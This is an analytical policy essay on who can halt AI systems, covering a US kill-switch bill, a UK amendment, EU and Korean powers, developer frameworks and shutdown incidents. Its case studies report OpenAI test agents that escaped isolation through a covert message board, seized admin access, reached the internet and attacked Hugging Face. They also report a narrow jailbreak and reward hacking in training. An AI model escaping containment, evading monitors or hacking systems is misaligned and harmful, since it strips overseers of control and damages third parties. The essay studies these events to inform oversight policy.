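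The company has 48 hours after the order to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but the petition does not suspend the order. The Secretary has five days to reply, and silence counts as a refusal. A company that used its full 48 hours could therefore wait a week after the order for an answer from the official who issued it. The company also has 60 days after the order is issued to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

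Keeping the order in force makes sense because any company could otherwise defeat an emergency stop by filing a form. But the bill provides no compensation for a company that the Secretary stops by mistake. It also sets no expiry date for an order and does not state what a company must show before it can restart. By the time a wrongly stopped company won in court, its customers might have moved elsewhere.

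### Penalties, and people the bill leaves out

After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, the Secretary may fine a company up to $2 million for each day it violates the law, or up to $20 million a day if the violation concerns an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days. The fine would matter much less to the largest developers, since a model that brings in more than $7.3 billion a year brings in more than $20 million a day. The fine could still exceed the profit from such a model, and the Attorney General can also ask a court to intervene, so defiance would be riskier than these figures suggest. Still, a fine tied to revenue would deter the largest developers better.

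The bill does not authorise anyone at these companies to stop a system before the Secretary acts, and it contains no safe harbour for an employee who does so in good faith. A developer's on-call officer who suspended the model would have no more protection than she has now. The same is true of the grid engineer, whose employer the bill does not cover. The bill also does not protect a developer from claims by customers who lose money because the developer obeyed an order.

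Marlin also points out that criminals can run open or foreign copies of a model that no American order can reach. He concludes that the bill would control providers but do little about crime. This is a serious objection to the bill as a defence against misuse, but a weaker one when the danger comes from a commercial model that thousands of businesses use through its developer.

Like Kennedy's bill, this one will lapse if the current Congress ends without passing it.

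### Britain's "last-resort" clause

Sobel proposed new clause 12 (NC12) to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates Britain's security rules for essential services and extends them to data centres and more technology suppliers. Eleven other MPs sponsored it: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and an independent. The text, UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), differs from the American bill on most important points.

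| | AI Kill Switch Act | NC12 |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | Secretary of State, with no consultation specified |
| What the order reaches | A large AI company's technology | A data centre, or an AI system that it uses or deploys |
| Trigger | A determination that an incident has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that a compromise linked to AI poses a catastrophic risk |
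| Preparation | Technical capability to stop | Equipment, a secure channel to the minister and regular drills |
| Report to legislators | Required, with no deadline | Within seven days, followed by a debate in each House |
| Courts | Review on a petition within 60 days | High Court may confirm, vary or cancel requirements and order compensation |
| Restart | No conditions | Incident report and measures to prevent a recurrence |

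NC12 sets a high bar for the scale of the danger and a lower one for certainty. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that a network or information system had been compromised and that an AI system had caused or contributed to this. The compromise would also have to carry a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life. A faulty scheduler at one electricity company would probably not qualify, but the same fault at every electricity company in the country probably would, and the minister could act before any power cuts began.

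An order to a data centre works even when nobody knows who built the system inside, or when its developer refuses to cooperate. But it may also cut off others who rely on the same building, such as hospitals and banks, and NC12 does not expressly require choosing the least disruptive stop.

The clause was also less complete than its supporters suggested. It provided that regulations "may" give the minister these powers, so even if Parliament had passed it, there would have been no kill switch until the government wrote the regulations. Sobel told the Commons that any operator that received a direction would have an immediate right to apply to the High Court, but the text ties that right to enforcement action, such as closing premises or turning off systems, which the minister could take against a data centre suspected of neglecting its preparations. The clause does not expressly extend the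 right to an operator that simply obeyed a shutdown direction. That operator would apparently have to rely on ordinary judicial review, in which compensation is hard to obtain.

### What became of NC12

The Commons did not vote on the clause. Sobel said during the debate that he would not push it to a vote and hoped the minister would consider adding it to the bill. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three proposals that MPs voted on that day, which concerned digital sovereignty, a register of hostile states, and sharing information with countries that lack fair trials. MPs rejected all three and then passed the bill without a formal vote.

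The minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that the bill already contained a suitable power. The Secretary of State could give directions to a regulated organisation if a compromise of its systems, or the threat of one, created a risk to national security. He said such a direction could require the organisation to stop using an AI model and isolate it. He agreed to meet Sobel and Ward to discuss it further.

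This power is wider than NC12 in one respect, because it requires only a risk to national security and covers threats as well as actual compromises. But it applies only to organisations that the bill regulates. The minister could probably order the electricity company to disconnect the agent, but it is much less clear whether the power extends to the developer. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which records the amendments members of the House of Lords had proposed by 26 August, includes one whose stated purpose is to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service covers generative AI models. If it does not, the minister could tell a developer's regulated customers, one after another, to stop using a model, but could not tell the developer to withdraw it.

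The government's amendments in the Lords would change the existing provisions on these national-security directions and add a clause on "vendor-related directions". This fits the approach Narayan defended in the Commons, when he said in answer to a different proposal that the bill deliberately avoided singling out technologies.

The peers Lord Clement-Jones (Liberal Democrat), Baroness Kidron (no party) and Baroness Harding (Conservative) have revived the last-resort clause. Their version covers AI systems "deployed on a substantial scale" and imposes the preparation duties on the companies that deploy them as well as on data centres. This is an improvement because many models that British customers use may run on servers abroad. A company that failed to prepare as required would commit an offence, for which an individual could face up to two years in prison.

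However, the peers introduced a drafting error in the revision when they inserted a new subsection on penalties without updating the references that follow it. The duty to tell an operator about its right to go to the High Court now refers to the penalties subsection instead of the enforcement powers. A court might well work out what the peers meant, but an emergency law should not rely on that for an operator's main safeguard.

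Clement-Jones has also proposed giving powers to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The Institute could set safety standards for certain frontier systems, inspect them, and require a company to suspend or restrict a system that did not meet the standards. These powers would apply where a system's capabilities posed a material risk to the security of essential services. Unlike the last-resort clause, they would let officials act on test results before anyone had compromised a network. They would also put the decision closer to the people who understand the evidence. Neither proposal gives any authority to staff at an operator or developer.

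### Powers that already exist in Europe and South Korea

Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a developer restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the European market, withdraw the model or recall it. General-purpose models can perform a wide range of tasks and form part of many products. The Commission may also request measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about large-scale harm in the EU. A developer that refuses a request faces the same maximum fine as an operator that breaches Article 26. For a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is 3 percent of turnover, or $600 million. The American penalty would reach that amount after thirty days of defiance.

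The Commission's procedure is better suited to a danger that emerges over weeks. It can demand documents, evaluate the model through an interface or its source code, and hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests any action. These steps would not help much if the grid agent suddenly started sending strange commands. The power also applies to the developer, so the Commission could not use it to make a cloud company disconnect a server.

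South Korea's emergency shutdown provision, in a general law on digital technology called the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, comes closer to what supporters of a state power want. The head of any central agency can request a shutdown, so the ministry responsible for electricity could act on a grid emergency without first persuading a separate AI authority. That should save time and leave the decision to officials who know the industry. However, two agencies could make conflicting requests if they disagreed about a system they both relied on.

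The Korean exception for "good cause" addresses a problem that the American bill does not. If the grid agent was halfway through a switching sequence, the electricity company could say that stopping immediately would be more dangerous than stopping in five minutes. But a company that merely wanted to keep earning could say something similar, and officials would have little time to check. The trigger, imminent harm to life or body, is also narrow, and would probably not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which threatened computers and data.

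### Perez's proposal for several layers

Each of these powers depends heavily on one kind of recipient. The Kill Switch Act and the Commission's power concentrate on the developer, while NC12 began with the data centre. Perez's survey found no binding AI law that covers the servers, chips or power supply behind a deployment. Perez proposes a layered regime in which companies would have to keep a means of stopping a system at several sites, public authorities would have power over the infrastructure it runs on, and the people deciding on a stop would have access to the evidence.

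On the grid, the law could require the electricity company to maintain a control over the switching interface, the developer to maintain one over access to the model, and the cloud company to maintain one over the server. Officials could then choose which control to use, and if one failed, the agent would still not run unchecked. The extra protection is worth having only if the companies secure and test every control.

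The argument that only the state can act on several companies at once supports the public power over infrastructure. That power would cover the copy of the agent on the second cloud company's server, and it could fill the gap Colgan and colleagues found when they looked for an American authority able to cut the electricity quickly. Because it could harm bystanders so much, it makes most sense when the narrower controls have failed or nobody can find the person who holds them.

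Access to evidence may be what most helps the other layers work. Under the Kill Switch Act, the duty to preserve telemetry begins only when the Secretary issues an order, and the company's report may arrive two weeks after the event. An official who can see the records earlier has a better chance of ordering the right company to take the right step. But the developer would have good reason to worry about its trade secrets, and the electricity company about its customers' data, so the law would have to limit what officials could see and how they could use it.

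## The case for deciding case by case

Perez's layered regime would require legislators to decide in advance which controls each company must keep, who may use them and on what evidence. People who favor deciding case by case doubt that anyone can do this well for a technology that changes every few months. They think that the people dealing with a problem when it happens, relying on existing contracts and laws, will usually choose a better way to stop a system than legislators could have prescribed years earlier.

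### Judgement instead of a list

The July attack on Hugging Face supports their doubt. OpenAI had meant its agents to work in isolation, but they communicated through a shared store of software components that they should only have been able to read. Perez, a specialist, acknowledges that his list of six places to halt an agent omits this channel, and none of the instruments he surveyed covers it, so a legislature could miss it too.

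A list of triggers could fail on the electricity grid too. Suppose the duty engineer may intervene only when the agent sends a switching command to a substation with no scheduled work. One night every command matches the schedule, but the agent has arranged the work so that a hospital depends on a single line. An experienced engineer would see the danger, but the trigger has not occurred. This is a good reason to word her authority broadly, but not to deny her any, because a rule can give her the authority and let her judge the evidence.

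Developers also know things about their models that no statute could contain. After the export-control directive in June, Anthropic trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the demonstrated way around its safeguards, and the government let the models return in stages. Legislators could not have specified that fix in advance. But even a developer that knows its model well can fail to notice what the model is doing, as when OpenAI took four days to recognise its own agents.

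Some developers have stopped work without any law requiring it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had rolled back some training of Mythos Preview in February after finding reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task properly. It had also frozen some of its training environments in April. Perez notes that Anthropic disclosed neither step at the time, so outsiders could not judge whether it had acted soon enough. Both steps affected training, and pausing training does not cut off customers.

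Existing law gives companies further reasons to act. A company that keeps running a system it knows to be dangerous may have to compensate the people it injures, under negligence law or its own contracts. Product-safety agencies can force recalls of some dangerous goods. Computer-crime law punishes break-ins, and in June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to prioritize cases in which someone uses AI to illegally enter or damage a computer. An owner ordinarily needs no permission to switch off its own machine. But these laws mostly apply after the harm has happened, and each company must still work out who should act during the night.

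Perez found that the missing element for AI agents was mostly technical, which somewhat supports the case for discretion, but the finding rests on only 35 incidents. Technology was missing in 30 of them, and only six of those 30 involved software agents. Most of the rest involved vehicles or robots. Missing technology is also a reason to make developers build it, which would take a law or a very reliable promise.

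Mistaken laws can also be hard to remove. An essay in Lawfare argues that laws without expiry dates tend to stay on the books, even when lawmakers think of them as experiments. Congress could meet this objection by adding an expiry date to the bill. In defense of New York's RAISE Act and similar safety bills, the Institute for Law & AI replies that if modest laws fail, the likely result is worse law or no law.

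### Thierer's criticisms of the AI Kill Switch Act

Soon after the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticised it in an interview for Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He does support some federal law on AI, and in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025) he urged Congress to act promptly on a national framework. R Street's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises his general view that experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with specific abuses.

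In July, Thierer told Reason that the Hugging Face attack seemed to involve a system that "was directed to do something, and then did it". Reports published in late August found that the agents had set up their own message board and attacked Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI's scoring program worked. That goes well beyond following directions. His conclusion that the attack did not by itself justify a government-mandated switch is better supported, because Hugging Face ended the attack without a federal order.

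He also thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He is probably right about an attack that lasts a few hours, because the bill would require consultation and set a long reporting deadline. But the bill would also require developers to be able to stop their models, and a developer could do so without waiting for an order. A federal order would be more useful against a danger that lasts for days, such as a fault in a model that its developer refuses to withdraw.

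Thierer mainly worries that the power would be abused. He considers it "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways", and he raises the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Reason describes a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its supporters abandoned partly because government control of the network might threaten speech and create a single point of failure.

Part of the answer is that officials already have such power, with fewer limits. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein concludes from the June directive that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Even Anthropic, the target of the directive, accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, and asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair,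 clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Kill Switch Act, with its defined triggers and court review, would come closer to this than an unpublished directive.

This answer is incomplete, because the bill does not appear to remove the export-control power, so it would add a second power. It also does little about free speech. An order to withdraw a popular model would interrupt many lawful conversations along with the dangerous use, and a court would review the order only afterwards.

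Thierer also warns that companies may settle for a "lowest common denominator regulatory standard", which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety" in place of competition. This could happen where companies already do better than the law would require. But the frameworks that leading developers publish barely mention stopping a running model, so there is little public competition in this area for a standard to replace. Customers also ask for more than the law demands. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Nikki Bhargava of the law firm Reed Smith says some companies already want kill-switch provisions in their contracts because legislation sometimes sets only a minimum. Still, the bill could create a false baseline in one way, because a developer could comply without ever rehearsing a shutdown, and its customers might take compliance as proof that the switch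 works.

Finally, Thierer fears that the bill would put American developers at a disadvantage, since "American law does not govern Chinese systems or global systems". He compares AI with drones, which deliver blood to remote villages in Africa but, he says, are not allowed to do so in the United States. The comparison is loose because, according to Reason, the drone rules imposed years of approvals, whereas the Kill Switch Act would not require approval before a release. Bhargava acknowledges that building the switch would still be costly and burdensome. But Chinese companies also have to follow stopping rules. Since July 2026, a provider of human-like AI services in China must limit the service's functions or stop it when the provider discovers a major security threat. Perez considers the Chinese rules better suited to controlling information than to interrupting a system, so the burdens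 are not equivalent. Gary Barlet of Illumio told ITPro that uncertainty is often a bigger obstacle to adoption than regulation, and that companies invest more willingly when they understand the requirements.

Thierer's general view is compatible with a narrower law. The attack on Hugging Face was a concrete threat, and a requirement limited to systems that can do serious harm within minutes would be fairly targeted.

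### What developers have promised in writing

If legislators leave decisions about stopping to developers, the developers' published safety frameworks matter a great deal. Writing in early October 2026, Perez examined the then-current versions of four frameworks. He did not examine those from xAI, Meta or Amazon.

| Framework | What the company commits to do | Provision for a model already running |
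|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Delay development and deployment "as needed", in two of three scenarios about its competitors | None |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Withhold a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable | None |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Halt further development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards | None |
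| Microsoft, Responsible AI Standard 2 (June 2022) | Help overseers understand when and how to interrupt a system, and describe how to roll it back or turn features off | Discontinue a system that proves unfit for a use, or else close the gap or stop presenting that use to customers |

The frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do not name anyone who may halt a running model. Microsoft's standard refers to the people responsible for oversight, but Perez finds that it does not require anyone to build a way to interrupt a system.

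The companies may be able and willing to stop a model despite these gaps. Anthropic withdrew two models in June, and any of the four may have better internal procedures than its public ones. But outsiders lack a stated condition for withdrawal and a named person they could hold to it.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows how much discretion a framework can leave to a company. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused whatever internal work with the model did not meet strengthened security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but it continued development. This may have been a sensible response to uncertain evidence, but it also shows why an outsider would find it hard to tell whether a company had kept a promise to halt.

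The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models comes closest to a written promise about models already on the market. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act. Signatories assess their own models and commit to restrict, withdraw or recall any whose systemic risks they do not find acceptable.

### The White House accord and early access

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments, an approach that Trump called "self-policing". Each company is to have four layers of control:

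- technical controls that monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks those controls and fixes problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the team and the auditor.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single method of testing. Perez finds nothing in it about halting a system. The internal team might need to suspend a model to fix a problem, but the accord does not give the team the right to do so against the wishes of the executives who sell the model. The board committee and the auditor could still help, because people with less interest in sales would learn of the danger. The text even allows that turning these steps into law over time may make sense.

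The signatories have since accepted some deadlines. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a White House statement about a meeting on 3 December. The companies promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also agreed to announce a timetable for technical controls that stop models from entering other systems unexpectedly. Deadlines make promises easier to check, but none of the promises Sputnik reports covers shutting down a running model.

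Separate agreements give government testers access to models before their public release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024 with the federal body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined by May 2026. Trump's executive order in June directed officials to work with developers to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

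Early access can delay a risky release, as it did with GPT-5.6, but it gives nobody authority over a model already in use. Its terms are also hard to examine. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reports that the White House met with leading developers in August and that smaller developers were discontented. A president can also revoke a predecessor's order. Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, 17 months before he signed his own (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026).

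### Shutdown clauses in contracts

Customers can try to get by contract what these voluntary arrangements leave out. Bhargava advises those who ask for a shutdown clause to decide when and to what extent they would use it, to limit the danger without crippling a technology they have paid for.

A useful clause for the electricity company would let the duty engineer notify the developer directly. Within minutes, the developer would have to stop the model from answering the company's requests, even if the developer had not yet agreed that there was a danger. It would also have to keep the records. A large electricity company might well obtain such a clause, but a small one would probably have to accept the developer's standard terms.

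The clause should also settle who pays for any harm, because a court may find that hard to decide. Bhargava points out that when a customer has adapted a supplier's model with its own data, someone must trace the harm through the model, the data and the way both companies managed them.

A contract this detailed gives the engineer authority before the emergency, so anyone who relies on it already accepts much of the case for deciding in advance. The remaining disagreement is about whether the parties or the legislature should write the terms, and what happens to people who have no contract.

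### Whose system is it?

Discretion works best when an owner stops its own system. The electricity company can revoke the agent's credentials tonight. It knows whether its staff can schedule the crews by hand, and it would suffer much of the harm from wrongly stopping the agent or wrongly leaving it running. A statute giving it permission would add little, and a badly drafted one could bring the overreach that Senator Paul feared.

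Inside the company, the more senior person decides. The engineer may want to suspend the agent, but her manager, who would then have to call in a night crew, may tell her to wait. The rule that protects workers who refuse life-threatening tasks probably would not help her, because the danger is to other people and she wants to stop a machine, not refuse a task. The developer's safety framework does not protect her either. Her employer could promise to support her, but a manager determined to keep the agent running is unlikely to propose such a promise.

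A customer is more independent of its supplier than an employee is of her manager, but it may not know which AI functions it needs to stop. Bhargava says that companies, especially larger ones, do not always know when a supplier has turned on AI functions in its software. The electricity company might suspend its scheduling agent and then discover that its outage-reporting software had a second agent with access to the same substations. If only the supplier could disable that agent, and it took until morning to do so, the company might have a claim for damages, but the claim would not stop the agent from sending commands overnight.

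Discretion helps least against a rival's system. An electricity company might find that a neighbouring company's agent keeps taking lines out of service and pushing dangerous amounts of power onto its own lines. The company has no contract with its neighbour that covers the agent. It could disconnect the two grids, as Hugging Face defended its own computers, but that might cut off households on both sides. Otherwise it can telephone the neighbour, complain to a regulator or ask a court for an order, but the neighbour may suspect its motives because the two compete. If its engineers broke into the neighbour's computers to stop the agent, they would probably be committing a crime.

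## How AI systems have been stopped so far

The two stops of mid-2026, Anthropic's withdrawal of its models and Hugging Face's defence against OpenAI's agents, show how case-by-case arrangements work in practice.

### Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. The two were the same model, according to Perez, but classifiers in Fable diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic did not need a federal licence to release either version.

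At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, three days after Fable's public release, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that the letter gave no specific details of the national-security concern. According to the headline of an Axios article that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down. It is unclear how long officials had deliberated, but the government had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release.

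The directive cited national-security authorities, but Perez notes that its legal basis remains unstated. The government has not published the directive, so outsiders rely largely on Anthropic's account of it. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*, an entry in a database of government measures, classifies the directive as an export ban and lists Anthropic's statement as a "non-official" source.

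The directive did not order a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. But it covered foreigners living in the United States, so Anthropic could not comply just by blocking customers abroad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and says companies need to consider whether to have internal controls for checking nationality.

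This stop was broad partly because it used export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology. If the concern was a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards, a more suitable order might have required Anthropic to block that technique or disable some of the model's cybersecurity functions until it had a fix. American customers would then have kept most of the service.

Anthropic complied and objected on the same day. By its account, the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In a demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic called this a narrow jailbreak and said that no tester had yet found a universal one for Fable, which would unlock a wide range of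 dangerous abilities. It argued that probably no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying the same standard to all developers would halt essentially all new releases.

If Anthropic described the evidence fairly, it was a weak reason to withdraw a product from hundreds of millions of people (the company's figure). The government may have known something worse, but Anthropic could not respond to evidence it had not seen. A statute requiring written reasons, even confidential ones, would have given the company something to respond to.

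Anthropic needed 19 days to fully restore Fable. The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos in late June and, according to Perez's sources, there was also a commitment to protocols for future releases. With a new classifier blocking the demonstrated jailbreak, Anthropic regained access on 30 June and made Fable available worldwide again on 1 July. Perez approves of this staged, evidence-based reopening, but the two sides worked out its conditions after the stop. Another developer that received such a directive now would not know what it had to show, or to whom, before it could restart.

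### What Executive Order 14409 did and did not authorise

President Trump had signed his order on AI on 2 June, ten days before the directive, but the text of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) does not support the idea that it led to the directive. The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework for showing models to the government before release. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models had strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". None of this was due by 12 June, and the framework concerned models awaiting release, whereas Fable was already on the market.

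The order did not block the directive either. It declined to authorise compulsory licensing, but it did not forbid officials to restrict a model under another law, and section 5(a) preserves the authority that other laws give government departments. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the United States, so Anthropic could not have sued to hold the government to a voluntary approach.

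The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, accordingly treats the suspension of Anthropic's models as a separate approach from the order. It suggests Congress may want to consider how the suspension affects companies' compliance with the voluntary scheme. This matters in cases like OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 that same month, because even a voluntary request may be hard to refuse when the government has just forced a competitor's product off the market.

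### How the Hugging Face attack unfolded

OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. The agents communicated through Artifactory, a shared store meant to supply them with software packages. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the sequence below, with times in UTC.

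| Date | What happened | Who acted, and how |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board in the store and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report mentions no stop |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags scanning of the research network, and responders trace it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the store | OpenAI takes the store offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
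| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume | OpenAI restarts them after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through a different flaw | OpenAI does not stop them |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face defends its own systems |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | OpenAI contacts it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raises an alert at 12:03 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
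| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and blocks ExploitGym from running |

Hugging Face owned the computers under attack, so it needed no permission to stop the activity. In a statement that Perez quotes, OpenAI credited Hugging Face's security team and AI agents with detecting and stopping it. But Hugging Face could only shut the attackers out. The agents ran on OpenAI's servers, so only OpenAI, or a company that controlled those servers, could end the runs. Nobody had yet dealt with the source of the attack when, on 19 July, agents in a separate OpenAI test found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator access.

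METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) suggests that Hugging Face's defences may not have been the only reason the attack ended. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. They report that many agents' runs cut off early on 12 July and that the attack wound down after that, but they do not know why so many runs ended then.

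OpenAI learned of its own role almost by accident on 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail of the incident. Perez's figure of four days for tracing the attack fits the time since Hugging Face's announcement, but OpenAI took a week from the last day of the intrusion.

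### Could anyone have halted the agents sooner?

OpenAI owned the agents and ran the tests, so it could lawfully have stopped them at any time from May onwards. OpenAI's report does not say which employees had the authority to end a run, or whether anyone waited for permission. METR's report does not answer these questions either, because OpenAI's investigation process was outside its scope.

On 19 July, 5 hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first recorded stop. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained full control of a machine that the secret store ran on. Responders may have spent those hours working out what the alert meant, looking for the runs or waiting for a decision. A rule that let them act without permission would have shortened only the wait for a decision.

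The people who responded to the 27 June alert knew which test was involved and that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a route into the network. They had enough information to consider stopping the run, but they advised against it. As far as OpenAI's report shows, they misjudged the evidence. More authority would probably not have changed their advice, but a rule requiring a pause whenever supposedly isolated agents communicate might have. OpenAI also says that in early July the leaders of incident response did not yet see the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts these among several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

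Restarting the tests on 7 July may have been the most damaging decision. OpenAI had blocked the vulnerable routes through the store and removed a credential that the agents shared. These repairs dealt with the flaw the agents had used, but not with their persistence in looking for another. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents were on the internet again. OpenAI's report does not name anyone who approved the restart. If approval had required an explanation of the agents' behaviour as well as a repaired store, the tests might well have stayed closed for longer.

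OpenAI has since adopted rules that resemble standing authority. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to terminate evaluations automatically when nobody answers. It plans to settle "decision rights", including who may approve a restart.

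The 30-minute rule makes uncertainty a reason to stop, the reverse of what happened on 27 June. The rule would be stronger if it also protected employees who pause an expensive experiment over a false alarm, but OpenAI's report does not mention such protection. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but METR's investigators did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

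### Stops ordered by the owner

Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it took several attempts to stop the model that had driven most of the attack, an internal research model it had never intended to release. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the model's family was shut down. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model itself and of others derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down another, little-used version from the same family that it had missed earlier.

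OpenAI, the owner, had undisputed authority and strong reason to act, but it still needed nine days from the discovery to find everything. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a company to confirm that it has obeyed a government order. OpenAI could have given that confirmation in good faith on 23 July and been wrong. An inspector who relied on the company's list of running systems would have made the same mistake.

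The owner also made the decision when Anthropic rolled back training in February and froze some training environments in April, and when OpenAI partially paused work on Astra in August. These cases show that developers will interrupt research even when this sets them back somewhat, but none of the pauses cut off paying customers. OpenAI says the agents' activity never affected the availability of its products.

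### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez's study of incidents gives a broader picture than these few cases. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms that a non-profit maintains. His copy dates from May 2026, so it excludes the June directive and the July attack. He set aside 80 incidents to develop his questions, and Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each coded the rest independently.

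The models first removed 187 incidents in which the AI system was not central to the harm, which left 1,213. They then recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Where the models' answers differed, Perez used fixed rules to choose between them, and he judged the hard cases himself.

The 80 percent in which nobody stopped the system amount to 972 incidents. A later apology, investigation or lawsuit did not count as a stop. In the other 241, something did:

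| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system, acting in real time | 32 |

The kill switch in the narrow sense has been the least common way to stop an AI system. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release after it produced racist messages. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. In 2022, a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. Each stop depended on an organisation having the authority to act and choosing to use it.

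Perez's distinction between a stop and a late reaction is not easy to follow. He counts it as a stop when Uber suspended self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. He does not count a shopping mall's decision to dock its security robots within days of one hitting a child, because the harm was already complete, but the same could be said of the Uber case. Classifying cases like these differently would change the 80 percent figure, and Perez calculates that deciding the contested cases the other way would raise it to about 86 percent.

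### Missing authority and missing technology

Perez judged that a stop was possible in principle in every incident. Where nobody stopped the system, he asked whether a means of doing so had been available. In 632 of the 972 incidents, something was missing. In 506 of these it was the legal or institutional authority to carry out or compel a stop, and in 126 it was a technology that somebody would have had to build. The balance varies a great deal with the type of harm:

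| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

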